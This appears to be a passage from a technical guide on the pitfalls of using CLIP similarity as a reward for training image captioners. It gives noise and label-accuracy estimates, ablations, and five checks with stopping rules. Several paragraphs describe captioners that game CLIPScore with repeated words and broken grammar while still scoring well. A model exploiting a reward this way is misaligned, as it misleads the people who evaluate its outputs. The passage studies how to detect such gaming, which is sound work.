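Two descriptions can mean the same thing and still get different scores. In the search experiments by Tran and Rossetto, the typical change in ranking was 0.57 on a scale from 0 (identical rankings) to 1 (no overlap). Trivial edits, such as changing punctuation or capitalization, altered the rankings more than their small effect on the text embedding would suggest. All the models were affected, though those with a more robust text encoder were affected less.

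Many video frames in those rankings probably have nearly equal scores, so a tiny change in score can move a frame a long way. How far a frame moves is therefore a poor guide to how often a preference label would change. That depends on how much wording affects the score compared with an error, and errors in long captions have small effects. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, only a quarter of the altered captions scored at least 0.8 points lower than the original. In many of the others, the error lay beyond CLIP's input limit.

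Suppose an error lowers a response's score by 0.8 points, and the wording of each response adds random noise with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two responses then has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the label is right with probability $\Phi(0.8/1.41)$, or 71%. Halving the noise raises this to 87%. Random noise mostly slows learning, but if the scorer consistently favors certain phrases, the policy learns that style too.

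To measure the problem, have a language model reword both responses in a few hundred pairs, check that the meaning is unchanged, and score them again. Let $f$ be the share of pairs in which the higher-scoring response changes. If the original and the new wording are equally good samples of how one might phrase the responses, the share of correct labels $a$ cannot exceed

$$a\le\frac{1+\sqrt{1-2f}}{2}$$

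If rewording reverses 32% of the pairs, at most 80% of the labels can be right. The true figure may be lower, because the scorer can also be consistently wrong. Averaging the score over several rewordings reduces the noise but requires generating more text.

### When CLIP also grades the result

A contrastive model used to evaluate a policy tends to reward the same faults as the one used to train it. Cho and colleagues tested captions by having CLIP ViT-B/32 use each one to find its original image among others. The captioner trained on CLIPScore alone repeated words and used broken grammar, yet CLIP found the right image from its captions 42.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for human captions. This shows that CLIP can match the captioner's output to images more easily, and perhaps that the output contains distinctive detail, but it is little evidence that these captions are better than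 human ones.

Moratelli and colleagues used the same kind of test. Captions from their best captioner retrieved the right image 47.1% of the time, up from 24.8% before reinforcement learning, but they ran the retrieval with ViT-B/32, the model they had fine-tuned to produce the reward.

People gave a more mixed verdict on the captioner that Cho and colleagues trained with the grammar reward. Ten annotators compared its captions with those of the captioner trained only on human captions, for 50 images. They preferred the new captions on attributes by 57% to 37%, and overall by 49% to 42%. On relations the result was 44.6% to 44.2%, a tie. Retrieval had improved from 21.8% to 35.8%, which gives no hint that relations had gained so little. (The paper describes the preference as strong, which suits the comparison with the CIDEr-trained captioner better than this one.)

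Another safeguard is to remove CLIP from training and see how much of the gain remains. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) did this for a system that rewrites prompts for image generators. Without any CLIP components, the system's score for structural accuracy fell by 0.94 points to 79.8, still 4.4 points above an earlier method. This is good evidence that the gain did not depend on CLIP, though it could still depend on the object detector and the BLIP model that supply the main reward. For preference pairs, training on random labels can similarly show how much of the gain remains without CLIP's labels.

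### Five checks, and when to stop

The following checks should be run on images outside the training data, before training and at regular intervals. They are listed roughly from least to most effort. The limits are rules of thumb based on sampling error.

1. Measure coverage beside CHAIR, along with length and repeated words. Stop if coverage falls and CHAIR doesn't, or if the original policy's descriptions, cut to the same length, have an equally low CHAIR. Stop at once if repetition rises clearly above its starting level.

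2. Break the results down by error type. For each type of AMBER question, average the accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no", so that a policy can't gain just by saying "no" more often. There are about 1,700 relation questions, so a fall of more than three or four points is unlikely to be chance. Stop if any type falls by that much, even if the total improves.

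3. Test the policy on swap errors. Show it the image with a correct and a swapped caption, ask which fits, and repeat with the captions in the other order. SugarCrepe has 912 such cases. Stop if accuracy drops by more than about four points. If it stays level while accuracy on replaced objects improves, training is doing no harm here, but one shouldn't claim that it reduces this kind of hallucination.

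4. Use a judge from another model family, one that has no CLIP encoder and supplied neither responses nor labels. Have it list the false statements in descriptions from before and after training, without telling it which is which. Stop when the similarity score keeps rising but the number of false statements no longer falls, and go back to the last checkpoint at which both were improving. In *L-CLIPScore*, a rise in the score from 76.3 to 82.3 accompanied a collapse in CIDEr, so the score alone would have pointed to the wrong captioner.

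5. Read a sample. Have at least two people compare descriptions of 100 images from before and after training, in random order and with the source hidden, and mark each false statement by type. They should also note important things that are missing. Stop if they find more false statements than before, or if they prefer the old descriptions in more than about 60 of the 100 cases. Stop too if a new fault appears in several descriptions, such as stock phrases or a list of nouns at the end, because further training on the same score will probably make it more common. Finding no such fault in 100 descriptions still leaves room for a true rate of up to about 3%.
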